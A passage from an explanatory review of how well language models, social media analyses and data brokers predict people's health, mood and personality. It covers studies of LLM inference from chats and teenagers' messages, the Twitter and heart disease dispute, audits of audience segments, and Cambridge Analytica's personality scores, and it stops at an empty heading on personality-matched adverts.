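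The agents' percentages cover only the facts they reported, so a missed fact doesn't lower the score. An agent could score 92% on someone without finding the one illness that person wants to hide. It would also score well on a person who had no secrets online.

### Facts people have given away and facts they haven't

Headline figures often combine two tasks. When someone asks a forum about their insulin pump settings, they have in effect said that they have diabetes, and a model only has to find and understand the post. When someone has diabetes but never mentions it, or feels lonely but writes cheerful messages, the model has to infer the condition or feeling from hints, if there are any.

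In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) mostly tested the first task, using simulated chats rather than social media posts or real users' messages. They took 240 profiles from a US national health survey and had one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, play each person in a chat about their troubles. Another model, GPT-5.4, played the chatbot without seeing the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each finished conversation and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, with up to three guesses for each.

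The model's first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. These figures cover only the 2,166 facts, out of 5,040, for which the model offered a guess. Across all 5,040, the first guess was right for 33%, and one of the three was right for about 41%. The 94.3% also includes a distress scale with only three levels, so three guesses were almost certain to include the right one.

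The model's first guesses about people's mental health conditions were right 95% of the time, compared with 93% for marital status and 40% for how often they got social or emotional support. It guessed at physical health conditions in only one of the 240 conversations.

The simulated people were also unusually open about their mental health. The model had enough information to guess how depressed the person was in 86% of the simulated conversations, compared with 27% of a set of real counselling sessions, even though both revealed about the same number of facts on average. Real people would therefore probably reveal less about their mental health than the study suggests, and more about their age, sex and education, which came up more often in the real sessions.

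### Eighty teenagers' private messages

Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, tested the second task on real people. They studied 80 American teenagers aged 12 to 18, recruited through a larger study of depression and suicide risk in pediatric clinics. Each teenager downloaded and donated their Instagram direct messages, about 2.4 million in total. The teenagers had written only 32% of these, and the rest came from almost 8,000 people they had talked to.

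The researchers didn't read the messages. Software removed names and places, and the language models ran on secure computers so that no message went to an outside company.

The teenagers also answered eight questionnaires with 45 scored questions in total. The questionnaires covered topics such as bullying, sleep and feelings of belonging, but none measured depression. The questions were about the past month, so the models received only messages from the 30 days before each teenager answered. These were a small part of the 2.4 million messages, since half of the archives went back about two years or more.

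Ding and colleagues tried four ways of giving the messages to ten models. In the simplest, the models read the messages in batches. In the second, the models first wrote structured notes on up to 25 conversations per teenager, chosen mainly for how busy and recent they were. In the other two, a search program picked out relevant excerpts, using either the questionnaire's own wording or phrases closer to how teenagers write, such as templates about still being awake at a certain hour. Searching with the teenagers' style of phrasing worked best overall, and the table shows its results, averaged over the ten models.

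| What the questionnaire measured | Correlation with the teenager's answers | Closeness of the predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Talking with friends online about mental health | 0.38 | 82% |
| Discrimination on social media | 0.31 | 87% |
| Bullying, exclusion and similar experiences | 0.27 | 92% |
| Sleep and social media | 0.05 | 74% |
| Belonging among friends and followers | 0.05 | 76% |
| Comparing oneself with others | −0.14 | 83% |
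| Supportive messages from friends | −0.22 | 69% |
| Problematic social media use | −0.23 | 74% |

The first three questionnaires mostly ask about events that can appear in a message, such as an insult or a conversation about self-harm, but the predictions were still weak. A correlation of 0.38 means that about 62% of teenagers predicted to be above average really were, and a correlation of 0.27 means about 59%. The 0.27 comes from the bullying comparison, which had fewer than 80 teenagers, so the usual formula for sampling error gives a range of about 0.04 to 0.47. The other methods had lower correlations on these three questionnaires, between 0.20 and 0.30 for the structured notes and between 0.09 and 0.18 for the two simpler methods.

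The first task looks harder in these results than in the profiling studies. Working out how often someone discussed their mental health with friends online requires little more than counting, but the models had only Instagram messages, and the teenagers may have talked elsewhere or remembered the month inaccurately. The profiling studies avoid this difficulty because they mostly score facts that a system or a reader has already found.

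For the other five questionnaires, the models were no better than chance at telling the teenagers apart. The negative correlations don't prove that the models reliably rank people backwards. The correlation for comparing oneself with others has a sampling range of about −0.35 to 0.08, which includes zero.

### How a score can be close and still tell nobody apart

The 83% for comparing oneself with others seems impressive until one looks at how Ding and colleagues calculate closeness:

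closeness = 1 − (size of the error) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

The questionnaire's score runs from 1 to 5, so the largest possible error is 4 points. A closeness of 83% means the predictions were off by about 0.7 points on average. Most people don't score 1 or 5, so a model can come that close by guessing a score near the middle for everybody.

Here is a made-up example with five teenagers:

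| Teenager | True score | Predicted score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Ben | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Cara | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Dan | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Eve | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The average error is 0.72, so the predictions are 82% close. But they rank the five teenagers in exactly the reverse order, with a correlation of −1. Someone using them to help the teenager who compares herself with others the most would pick Ana, who does it the least. Guessing 3 for everyone, without reading any messages, would be 85% close.

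If another model predicted a score exactly one point too high for each of the five, its closeness would be only 75%, but its correlation would be 1, and subtracting one point from each prediction would make it perfect. A model that guesses cautiously can therefore get a higher closeness score than one that has picked up real differences between people.

In the real data, the predicted scores for comparing oneself with others varied less than half as much as the teenagers' own scores. The questions about belonging have seven possible answers, and with the best search method the models chose the exact answer 16% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

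### Good reasons for wrong answers

The ten models write out their reasoning before answering. Ding and colleagues analysed 204 of these reasoning texts, half from more accurate predictions and half from less accurate ones. A language model first replaced the private messages quoted in them with short descriptions, such as "self-harm mention". The researchers then classified each sentence by its function, such as finding evidence, interpreting it or assigning a score.

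In the less accurate texts, the models often found real and relevant messages but inferred too much from them. One model cited a teenager's friends listening, replying kindly and offering practical help as direct evidence of support. It predicted a score of 3.8 out of 4, but the teenager's own score was 0. Another model treated affectionate emojis and frequent conversations as proof of belonging and predicted the maximum of 7 for a teenager who scored 2.

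The models also made the opposite mistake. One searched for signs that social media made a teenager anxious or kept them from other activities, found none, and predicted a score of 0. The teenager's actual score was 3.33 out of 4. The instructions allowed the models to give no answer if the evidence was insufficient, but this one took the lack of evidence to mean that the teenager had no problem.

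Ding and colleagues explain the failure on support by distinguishing the support friends offer from the support a person feels. That is plausible in general, but it doesn't fit their questionnaire very well, because the questions ask how often a friend or follower posted or messaged to help, to listen or to show that the teenager could count on them. A teenager who received such messages and answered "never" may have forgotten them or not seen them as help. Or the model may have mistaken support the teenager gave for support they received, a confusion the researchers found in other texts. Ding and colleagues' explanation fits the belonging questionnaire better, since it asks directly whether the teenager felt close to others and felt they belonged.

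A language model's written reasoning can make a wrong answer more convincing. The reader sees actual messages, dates and a sensible argument. People, like the model, jump from "her friends are kind to her" to "she feels supported", so without the teenager's own answer the reader has little reason to doubt the conclusion. An older model that outputs only a probability gives less of an impression that it understands the person, though experiments show that people can also believe automated profiles.

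Signs of care in a model's reasoning are only a modest guide to whether its score is accurate, because a model can check its work repeatedly and still give a badly wrong score. Sentences in which a model went back to check or correct an earlier step made up 37% of the more accurate reasoning texts and 28% of the less accurate ones.

### What a stronger model could fix

Ding and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers: two gpt-oss models from OpenAI, four versions of DeepSeek-R1, two Qwen3.6 models, GLM-4.5-Air and Magistral Small. The models had between 8 billion and 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers needed models that ran locally, to protect the messages, and that showed their reasoning. Stronger models, including open-weight ones, exist at the end of 2026. The published scores are averages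 over all ten models, so the best of them probably did somewhat better.

A stronger model could be better at finding evidence. Replacing the questionnaire's wording with more natural search phrases raised the correlation for conversations about mental health from 0.18 to 0.38, with the same models and messages. A stronger model might also make fewer mistakes about who did what. In one case, a model combined a teenager's messages about suicide with replies to friends who had raised the subject, and predicted a score of 3.5 for a teenager whose score was 0. In another, its output left open whether an insult in a group chat counted as a mean message to the teenager.

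Some evidence was missing only because of the test's design. About 14% of the items in the archives were photos, videos, calls, reactions and other non-text messages, and the models were given only their type and time. A model that could interpret images and sound might make better inferences using them, and posts or messages from other apps might also help.

No model can find evidence that isn't in the data, such as a teenager lying awake after watching videos and never mentioning it. A kind message can also comfort one teenager and make another feel pitied. Better searching didn't improve the results for support, where the closeness fell from 73% to 69% and the correlation went from −0.16 to −0.22.

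The limit is less absolute than it sounds, because online activity can predict a trait without any obvious connection to it, as Facebook Likes for "Curly Fries" did for intelligence. The ten models had no labelled data from teenagers to learn such links from, so they had to rely on general associations between words and feelings. Training on such data might turn some of the near-zero results into weak predictions, but the earlier studies of Facebook posts give no reason to expect strong ones.

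Asking people directly works better than reading their old posts, as the earlier results for depression showed. Ding and colleagues suggest using private messages to decide what to ask. A system could show a teenager the conversations in which friends offered help and ask how those conversations felt, instead of guessing. The researchers have not yet tested this.

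## Twitter and heart disease: regional averages and individual risk

The studies described so far predicted something about a person and checked it against facts about the same person. Researchers can also average what the residents of each area post and test whether the averages predict an official statistic, such as a death rate. Nobody has to donate an account or fill in a questionnaire, and the labels come from government records. The best-known study of this kind, *Psychological Language on Twitter Predicts County-Level Heart Disease Mortality* (Eichstaedt, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015), used tweets to predict death rates from heart disease in American counties. Journalists soon treated it as evidence about individual Twitter users.

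### Angry words and deaths in 1,347 counties

The researchers began with 826 million tweets from June 2009 to March 2010, part of a 10% sample that Twitter gave to researchers. They matched 148 million of these to counties using the locations in users' profiles. They kept the 1,347 counties that had at least 50,000 tweeted words and complete health statistics, where more than 88% of Americans lived.

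For each county, the researchers calculated the share of words that came from each of eight lists, such as a list of angry words. They compared these shares with the county's age-adjusted death rate from atherosclerotic heart disease, in which fatty deposits narrow the arteries. The death rate had a correlation of 0.17 with angry words and −0.11 with positive-emotion words. Both correlations are weak. At 0.17, about 55% of counties with above-average use of angry words also have above-average death rates. Adjusting for income and education weakened the correlations further, to between 0.06 and 0.12 for the lists of negative words and −0.05 for positive emotion.

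The famous claim came from a model that combined all the words, phrases, lists and 2,000 topics. In cross-validation, its predictions correlated with the true death rates at 0.42, compared with 0.36 for a model that used ten standard measures: income, education, the shares of Black, Hispanic, married and female residents, and the rates of smoking, diabetes, obesity and high blood pressure.

The tweets therefore did slightly better than the ten measures combined, with a p-value of 0.049 for the difference, just under the usual limit of 0.05. About 64% of the counties that the Twitter model predicts to be above average actually are, compared with 62% for the standard measures. Using both together gave a correlation of 0.42 again, so the tweets seem to contain most of the information about a county that the ten measures capture.

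Few of the people tweeting were at risk of dying from heart disease, since the median Twitter user was 31. Eichstaedt and colleagues' explanation is that young people's tweets reflect conditions they share with their older neighbours, such as local poverty or stress.

The age gap may be even larger. Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, estimated users' ages from their language in 2,041 counties. The typical county had a median age of about 22 on Twitter and 39 in the census. Pollsters usually correct such a gap by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Doing this did not improve the researchers' predictions of county health and often made them worse, partly because many counties had hardly any older users. Methods the researchers designed for such sparse data raised the variance explained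 by 17.8% on average.

### What Brown and Coyne tested

In *Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?*, Brown and Coyne (2018) reproduced the original results, including those of the prediction model, using the original team's data and software, but disputed what the results mean.

They first replaced heart disease with suicide as the outcome. If tweets measure a community's mood, they argued, that mood should show up more clearly in suicides than in a disease that develops over decades. They found suicide rates for 741 of the counties and tested the same word lists against them.

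| Word list | Correlation with heart disease deaths | Correlation with suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Negative relationships | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| Negative emotions | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Disengagement | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Positive emotions | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Engagement | −0.16 | −0.03 |

Counties with angrier tweets had fewer suicides. Suicides were more common in counties that tweeted more about hiking, romantic love and wonderful friends, and less common in counties that tweeted more about baseball and getting drunk. Brown and Coyne think anyone with enough word lists and imprecise data can find such links and make up a causal story to fit them.

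Brown and Coyne also tested the effect of removing "hate" from the negative-relationships list. Eichstaedt and colleagues had removed "love" from the positive-relationships list because it made up more than a third of the list's occurrences and mostly referred to things, not people. With "love" included, the list had correlated with more heart deaths, the opposite of what one would expect. The team had kept "hate", although it made up an even larger share of its list, about 42%. When Brown and Coyne removed it, the list's correlation with heart deaths, adjusted for income and education, fell from 0.107 to −0.005. That undoes the finding about negative relationships, although the anger list and the prediction model don't depend on it.

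The adjusted correlation between anger and heart deaths was 0.24 in the northern half of the counties and −0.02 in the southern half. It is hard to see why anger in a community would harm hearts in the north but not in the south.

The data have other weaknesses. The highest county death rate from this form of heart disease was almost 14 times the lowest, while for cancer the ratio was about three. Some of that spread probably arises because doctors differ in how readily they list heart disease on death certificates. In small counties, a few people can dominate the tweets. Residents of Montgomery County, New York, used one swear word and its variants 9,271 times, while residents of Jefferson County, Washington, used them nine times. Adjusted for population, the rate in Montgomery County was about 600 times as high.

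### The original team's reply

Eichstaedt reviewed the critique for PeerJ under his own name, and the exchange is public in the journal's *Review History*. He accepted that the data are noisy, but argued that noise makes it harder to predict counties the model has never seen, so the model reached the 0.42 correlation in spite of it. The correlation explains 17% of the differences between counties, which he called a relatively modest claim.

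He replied that suicide rates are higher in rural and high-altitude counties for reasons that have little to do with the general mood, including isolation and access to guns. When his team adjusted for altitude and the share of rural residents, the links between the word lists and suicide disappeared, but the links with heart disease remained. He thought a better measure of a county's mental health was the number of mentally unhealthy days that residents report in a government telephone survey, which correlated with the word lists in the same way as heart disease did.

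Brown and Coyne were not persuaded, because their point was that the link vanishes once someone thinks of the right adjustment. In *Response to Rebuttal Letter*, Eichstaedt answered that the critics had his code and could have tested any adjustment they thought his team had missed. The editor mostly sided with him and made Brown and Coyne change their title, which had begun "No Evidence That Twitter Language Reliably Predicts Heart Disease", into a question.

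Eichstaedt is right that random errors can't produce accurate predictions for new counties, but regional patterns can. The researchers assigned counties to the training and test sets at random, so a test county often had neighbours in the training set. If doctors in one region record heart disease as the cause of death more readily, and people there also write differently, the model can learn to identify the region from its tweets. Models in the mood studies similarly learned to identify the person. Leaving whole states out of the training set and testing on them would be a stricter test.

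Schneuwly, Grubenmann and colleagues (2019), in *Correlating Twitter Language with Community-Level Health Outcomes*, predicted counties' diabetes rates from tweets with a correlation of 0.73. Their model relied partly on features of African American English, which are common in the south-east, where diabetes is also common. For heart disease, their version of the 2015 method reached a correlation of 0.31 on tweets from 2014 and 2015, and a newer method reached 0.46. The signal therefore appears in more than one year's tweets, although the original method did worse than in the 2015 study.

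Nobody has established that the signal is specific to heart disease. Brock (2018), in *Are tweets a goldmine for psychologists or just a lot of noise?*, asked Eichstaedt whether the tweets might reflect something underlying most illnesses, and he said, "The jury is still out on this." *Predicting U.S. county opioid poisoning mortality from multi-modal social media* later found that negative emotions and boredom in tweets were also associated with opioid deaths, which fits the idea that the signal is a general marker of hardship.

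Brown made a more practical objection to Brock, which was that the best predictor of a county's future heart disease rate is its current rate. Eichstaedt called this "trivially true" and said that his team wanted insight into causes, not forecasts. That is a reasonable aim for a scientist, but a company would have little reason to buy the predictions, because the government already publishes the death rates.

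### From a county to a person

Even a perfect prediction for counties could be useless for judging one resident. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring a person's risk from an area's average. The table shows an invented example with three towns of four people each. It gives each person's number of angry words per 1,000 words tweeted, followed by their risk of a heart attack in the next ten years.

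| Town | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 1 word, 5% | 1 word, 15% | 9 words, 5% | 9 words, 15% | 5 words, 10% |
| Brook | 2 words, 6% | 2 words, 16% | 10 words, 6% | 10 words, 16% | 6 words, 11% |
| Colton | 3 words, 7% | 3 words, 17% | 11 words, 7% | 11 words, 17% | 7 words, 12% |

Anger and risk have a correlation of 1 across the town averages, but only 0.03 across the 12 residents. The six angriest and the six calmest residents have the same average risk, 11%. If an insurer gave the six calmest a discount, three of the people receiving it would have a risk of 15% or more.

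This happens because something about the towns, perhaps poverty, raises both numbers a little. Neighbours differ much more on each number, but their differences on one are unrelated to their differences on the other. Averaging cancels out the differences between neighbours and leaves only the small difference between towns.

In the example, each invented resident has both tweets and a heart risk, whereas the real county data combine a 25-year-old's tweets with a 75-year-old's death. Angry tweeters may still have less healthy hearts. Eichstaedt and colleagues cite research on individuals that links anger to heart disease, but Brown and Coyne cite a study of more than 150,000 Australians in which other differences between people explained much of the link between distress and heart disease. The county data can't settle the question because they never match a person's tweets with that person's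 health.

According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *A Twitter Eclipse of the Heart*, Eichstaedt told the audience at a public talk that on the whole the risk was higher "for somebody in this cluster". That is a fair guess about a stranger if you know only where they live, but an insurer knows much more about an applicant. In the Pennsylvania group's later study, even patients' own posts predicted their heart risk only weakly.

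### Cheaper insurance for optimistic tweeters

A paper published by The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, describes a tool from Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. The tool counted tweets in which people mentioned their own illnesses with phrases such as "I have". Its developers had trouble finding Twitter users who resembled the people that insurers cover.

In September 2016, Swiss Re cited the county study. A month later, a Reuters story that went well beyond the research appeared in Fortune as *Big Data Could Lower Insurance Rates for Optimistic Tweeters* (2016).

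| What Reuters reported | What the county study supports |
|---|---|
| Twitter predicted heart disease better than "all standard health and socioeconomic measures combined" | Twitter predicted counties' death rates slightly better than ten measures combined, 0.42 against 0.36 |
| Research suggests "a direct link" between positive posts and a lower risk of heart disease | Counties with more positive-emotion words had slightly fewer deaths, a correlation of −0.11, or −0.05 after adjusting for income and education |
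| Cheerful tweets "could help insurers to price premiums for individuals" | Nothing, because the study had no data on individuals' health |

Swiss Re's own statements were more cautious. Daniel Ryan, its head of digital analytics, expected most major insurers to absorb lessons from behavioural research within a few years, and wanted to rely more on data that people agree to share. The company had invested in digi.me, a start-up that planned to let people collect their own social media data and trade it for personalised deals. But executives said that monitoring Twitter was outside Swiss Re's remit and would need rigorous ethical checks first. The chief executive, Christian Mumenthaler, had said, "I personally would be cautious what I publish on the internet."

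Media coverage dropped the caution. Fierce Healthcare's *Social media, artificial intelligence could help payers price premiums*, written for health insurers, described a "direct connection" between optimistic tweets and a reduced risk of heart disease. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about the misuse of algorithms, objected to the Reuters headline in mathbabe's *What you tweet could cost you* (2016). She wrote that the headline mentioned only the winners, when the same scheme would shift costs to pessimistic tweeters. She added that no insurer was using Twitter data at the time, "at least not openly".

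Swiss Re is not known to have later sold insurance priced according to the mood of a person's tweets. The latest known sign of its interest is the 2019 paper by Schneuwly and colleagues, one of whom worked there. They wrote that their model could in theory rank a person's posts by health risk, but they had no individual health records to test this. They warned that the results might be unreliable and left the question for future research.

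### Google Flu Trends and the uses of area data

Eichstaedt and colleagues had pointed to Google Flu Trends as a model for their kind of research. It estimated the spread of influenza from people's Google searches, and at first gave earlier warning than the official figures. It later misjudged the flu season several times, as Brown and Coyne recount, and Google shut it down in August 2015, seven months after the heart disease paper came out. Such a formula works only while people keep searching in the same way, and a frightening news story can change what healthy people search for.

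One reviewer of Brown and Coyne's paper thought the comparison unfair, blaming Google's poor practices for the failure and noting that researchers have validated newer systems more carefully. Such data is also better suited to tracking flu than heart disease. A flu outbreak can grow within days, so a rough early estimate has some value, whereas a county's heart disease rate changes slowly and last year's figure is usually good enough.

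Okebalama, Eke and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Social Media as a Tool for Public Health*, a review that describes the research without pooling its results. They think social media can provide early signals of disease, mainly where official reporting is weak, and help track how communities respond. In India, for example, people shared reports of suspected cases in WhatsApp groups. Okebalama and colleagues treat social media as a complement to other systems in an outbreak, not a replacement. Health agencies often had no clear procedure for checking reports from social media, and false claims spread through the same channels as the warnings.

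## Commercial profiles: audits, sales claims and why buyers believe them

Companies sell predictions about individuals every day, mostly to advertisers. Their usual product is the audience segment, a list of people or devices that supposedly share a trait. The Markup's *From heavy purchasers of pregnancy tests to the depression prone* (2023) describes a database of 650,000 segments on the website of Xandr, Microsoft's advertising platform. Many were harmless, such as "Dunkin Donuts Visitors". Others targeted people who bought a lot of pregnancy tests, were interested in brain tumours, visited places of worship or were prone to depression.

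Sellers build most segments from browsing, purchases and public records rather than social media posts, and they rarely explain how. Like the user of a model trained on tweets, a buyer needs to know what share of the people in a segment have the trait and how common the trait is in the general population.

### Audience segments against people's own answers

Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield tested more than 90 segments from 19 data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people, in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (2019). A broker typically tracks a browser with cookies, small files that websites store on a device, and guesses the user's traits from the sites visited. Someone who reads about make-up, for example, might be listed as a woman. The researchers matched the brokers' cookies with members of a paid survey panel who had stated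 their age, sex and, in many cases, interests. They calculated the share of people in each segment who belonged there, which is the segment's positive predictive value.

| Segment | Brokers tested | Share who belonged in it | Share of the population who would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25 to 54 | 11 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Men | 14 | 42.3% | 50% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 6 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 9 | 25.7% | 18% |
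| Aged 35 to 44 | 10 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in travel | 16 | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in sport | 14 | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 8 | 82.1% | 48% |

By these figures, the average broker was less accurate than a coin toss at identifying men. Accuracy ranged from 25.7% to 62.7% across brokers. Shared devices explain some of the errors, since average accuracy was 51.4% in households without children and 37.2% in households with them.

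The comparison with chance is less certain than the table suggests. For most brokers, the researchers could check only men aged 25 to 44. By the paper's population figures, these men make up about 18% of internet users, so 24.4% may be somewhat better than random. The panel may also have had fewer men than women, in which case a random pick would also have scored below 50%. The interest segments probably look better than they are. Anyone who wanted to travel at least once counted as interested in travel, but the 56% baseline is the share of Australians with a passport. A baseline that matched this broad definition would be higher, which would make the gain smaller.

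Advertisers often hire a buying platform, which chooses the lists and websites and adjusts the mix during the campaign. Neumann and colleagues asked six platforms to show a charity's advertisement to men aged 25 to 54 in Australia, 100,000 times each. Nielsen, an audience measurement company, checked who had seen it. On average, 59% of the views went to men in that age group, with a range of 40% to 72%. The same result can also be correctly described as 123% better than the 26.5% expected by chance. Some of the gain may have come from the choice of websites rather than the lists, since a football site, for example, has many male readers.

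Targeting also costs money. Neumann and colleagues estimate that it raises the price of banner advertisements by 151% and of video advertisements by 58%. Dividing their prices by the share of views that reach the right people gives the cost of reaching them:

| Type of advertisement | Price per 1,000 views | Price per 1,000 views by the right people |
|---|---|---|
| Banner, no targeting | $1.67 | $6.30 |
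| Banner, targeted | $4.20 | $7.12 |
| Video, no targeting | $11.98 | $45.21 |
| Video, targeted | $18.90 | $32.03 |

On average, targeting therefore paid off for video but not for banners, though the result depended on the platform. With the best platform (72%), targeted banners would have cost $5.83, less than random ones. With the worst (40%), targeted video would have cost $47.25, more than random video.

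### Asking people about their own profiles

Until October 2018, Facebook let advertisers target users by attributes from data brokers, but it didn't show users which ones they had been assigned. In *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*, Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) found this out for volunteers by running a separate advertisement for each of 507 American attributes, with a code number hidden in a bland sentence. A browser extension recorded the numbers each volunteer saw, and each number meant that the volunteer had been assigned the matching attribute.

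In total, 183 volunteers rated 1,432 of their broker attributes. They called 40.6% completely accurate and 40.5% not at all accurate. Facebook's own inferences did better, with 51.7% rated completely accurate and 25.3% not at all accurate. Among the brokers' categories, shopping habits did best, with 26% rated not at all accurate, compared with 56% for investments and 61% for cars. One unemployed student was listed as a top-level executive, and some people who didn't drink were listed as likely buyers of alcohol. The volunteers thought about a quarter of the attributes with errors had fitted them better in the past.

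Some of these errors may have arisen when Facebook matched the brokers' files to its users, so the brokers' own records could be slightly more accurate. The ratings cover only attributes the brokers had assigned to people, so they don't measure how many car owners or investors the brokers missed.

Accuracy also depends on who is profiled. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), Neumann, Tucker and colleagues ran five field tests on 15 brokers and found that better-off people were more likely to have a profile, and that their profiles were more likely to be correct. In *Measuring Biases in a Data Brokers Coverage* (2022), Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski compared birth years in Experian's data with those in voter records and found stark differences by race, ethnicity, age and economic status. Many illnesses are more common among poorer people, so a health segment could be least reliable for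 the people most likely to be ill.

Newer checks also find high error rates. According to Digiday's *Future of TV Briefing*, Truthset compared data from 22 providers with its own panel of 1.4 million people and found an average error rate of 55% across 25 demographic categories. Truthset sells data checking, so it benefits from finding errors, but the companies it tests accept its figures when they rank well. Experian's *How accurate third-party data leads the way for advertisers* cites Truthset as proof that Experian leads in accuracy, and the same passage gives accuracy rates ranging from 32% to 69%.

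People who ask for their own files find similar problems. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), researchers requested their own data under California's privacy law. Four brokers sent vague inferences, with several age ranges for one person or contradictory interests, and two had wrongly marked a researcher as Hispanic or Spanish-speaking.

### What sellers of health segments measure

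None of these audits covered medical conditions. Brokers' catalogues include ailments and medications, but the volunteers in Venkatadri and colleagues' study did not rate any health categories. There seems to be no published independent audit of health segments, and the available figures come from sellers.

In a fact sheet, the health data company IQVIA (2022) says it uses machine learning to link consumer demographics with patient records, and then offers advertisers groups of people likely to have a given condition. It grades each group with an audience quality index, in which 100 is the national average. An index of 250 means the condition is 2.5 times as common in the group as in the country.

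For a condition that 5% of people have, an index of 250 means that 12.5% of the group have it and 87.5% don't. IQVIA's groups contain between 5% and 40% of the people an advertiser can reach. A group containing 5% of those people, with an index of 250, would include 12.5% of everyone with the condition (5% × 2.5). Under the bell-curve assumption, a model with an AUC of about 0.65 could produce such a group. Body-mass index achieved about the same AUC for diabetes in Merchant and colleagues' study.

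The index also doesn't measure what a list adds beyond age and sex, because it compares the group with the whole country. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 11.6% of Americans had diabetes in 2021, and 29.2% of those aged 65 or older. A list of everyone aged 65 or older would therefore have an index of about 250 for diabetes. A drug company could make such a list from dates of birth, without any machine learning. Still, an index of 250 can be worth paying for, because showing an advertisement to the wrong people costs little.

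### A commercial personality tool

In *Predicting Personality from Social Media Text*, Golbeck (2016) tested a tool from the company Receptiviti that scores people on the five main personality traits from their writing. The tool is based on LIWC, a widely used program that counts words from psychologists' lists. Golbeck ran the tool on four social media datasets containing posts and questionnaire scores for nearly 9,000 users. Its average error was between 15% and 30%, higher than that of other personality prediction algorithms in the literature.

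Guessing the average can come as close as a tool with a 15% error, as with the teenagers' questionnaires. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, a typical standard deviation is about 0.7 points, so someone who guessed the average for everybody would be off by about 0.56 points, or 14% of the four-point range. By that estimate, the tool did no better than a guess that ignores the posts, and at the upper end of Golbeck's range it did much worse.

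Golbeck found preliminary signs that the tool might still rank groups of people correctly, which she thought could be enough for many uses. That might satisfy a company comparing the customers of two brands.

### Cambridge Analytica's claims

The best-known seller of personality predictions was Cambridge Analytica, the main brand used by the British firm SCL. *We've modeled every personality of every voter in the United States* (Miller, 2015) quotes an interview in which Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, made the claim in the title. In 2016 the firm advertised up to 5,000 pieces of data on every American adult. IAPP's *Company says it can determine voters personality to help target for campaigns* reports that Eitan Hersh, a political scientist then at Yale, called the firm's claims "basically impossible".

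The scores came from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, who told the UK Parliament how he made them in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018). In the summer of 2014, a survey company paid 200,000 to 300,000 people three or four dollars each to answer questions and log in to an app through Facebook. The app collected their Likes and, unless privacy settings prevented it, their friends' Likes. Kogan's company then predicted personality from Likes, the method Kosinski and Stillwell had published the year before. By his account, the pair were going to build the models until they asked for $500,000, which SCL thought was too much for something with no commercial record.

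Kogan told MPs that the scores were "highly inaccurate". He estimated that they were right on all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong on all five for about 6%. They were better than a random guess, but worse than assuming that everyone was average.

These numbers are less damning than they seem, and they fit the published research well. Kogan's statement doesn't define "right", but suppose he sorted people into low, middle and high thirds on each trait. Random guesses would then be right on all five traits for 0.4% of people and wrong on all five for 13%. If errors on different traits are unrelated, a model that is right 40% of the time on each trait would get all five right for 1% of people and all five wrong for about 8%, close to his figures. Mõttus calculates that a correlation of about 0.25 gives a 40% hit rate. The average correlation in the meta-analyses of social media and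 personality is slightly higher, at about 0.3.

A real but weak signal can also do worse than the average. Suppose the predicted scores are spread as widely as the true ones and have the same mean. Then

average squared error = 2 × (1 − r) × variance of the true scores

Guessing the average for everyone gives a mean squared error equal to the variance, so the predictions are worse than that guess whenever r is below 0.5. At r = 0.25, their squared error is 1.5 times as large. Moving every prediction most of the way towards the average makes the scores more accurate but much less impressive to a client, because hardly anyone would then appear strongly neurotic or strongly extraverted.

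*Facebook data in Cambridge Analytica row 'highly inaccurate', says academic* (Guernsey Press, 2018) quotes Kogan calling the idea that the scores were accurate "scientifically ridiculous", but he was defending himself and had a reason to play them down. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), had no such reason and had searched the firm's computers. It found that SCL mostly used free, well-known software, and saw no sign that the firm had technology of its own. The models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but the ICO thought their accuracy on new people was "likely much lower". Internal messages showed that staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the firm was telling the public.

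The ICO also thought the figure of 5,000 data points might be an exaggeration. Its partial inventory for September 2015 lists about 50 data points per person from voter files, 500 from consumer records and 570 from Facebook Likes. The largest source had 3,000 per person but covered only 100 million people. Someone who appeared in all of these files would have had about 4,100 data points. The personality data covered 30 million people, 13% of the 230 million adults cited in the firm's marketing.

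Someone speaking for Cambridge Analytica later told The Spectator that the personality algorithm was an experiment, which the firm had "abandoned pretty early on". Kogan said in oral evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (2018) that he had heard Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was partly unhappy with the product.

The data collection was still harmful, because millions of people lost control of their information regardless of how accurate the scores were. The predictions of party loyalty were probably better than those of personality, since voter files contain some information about party loyalty. The ICO could not establish which data the firm used in which part of a campaign, so nobody knows whether the scores changed any votes.

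### Adverts matched to personality

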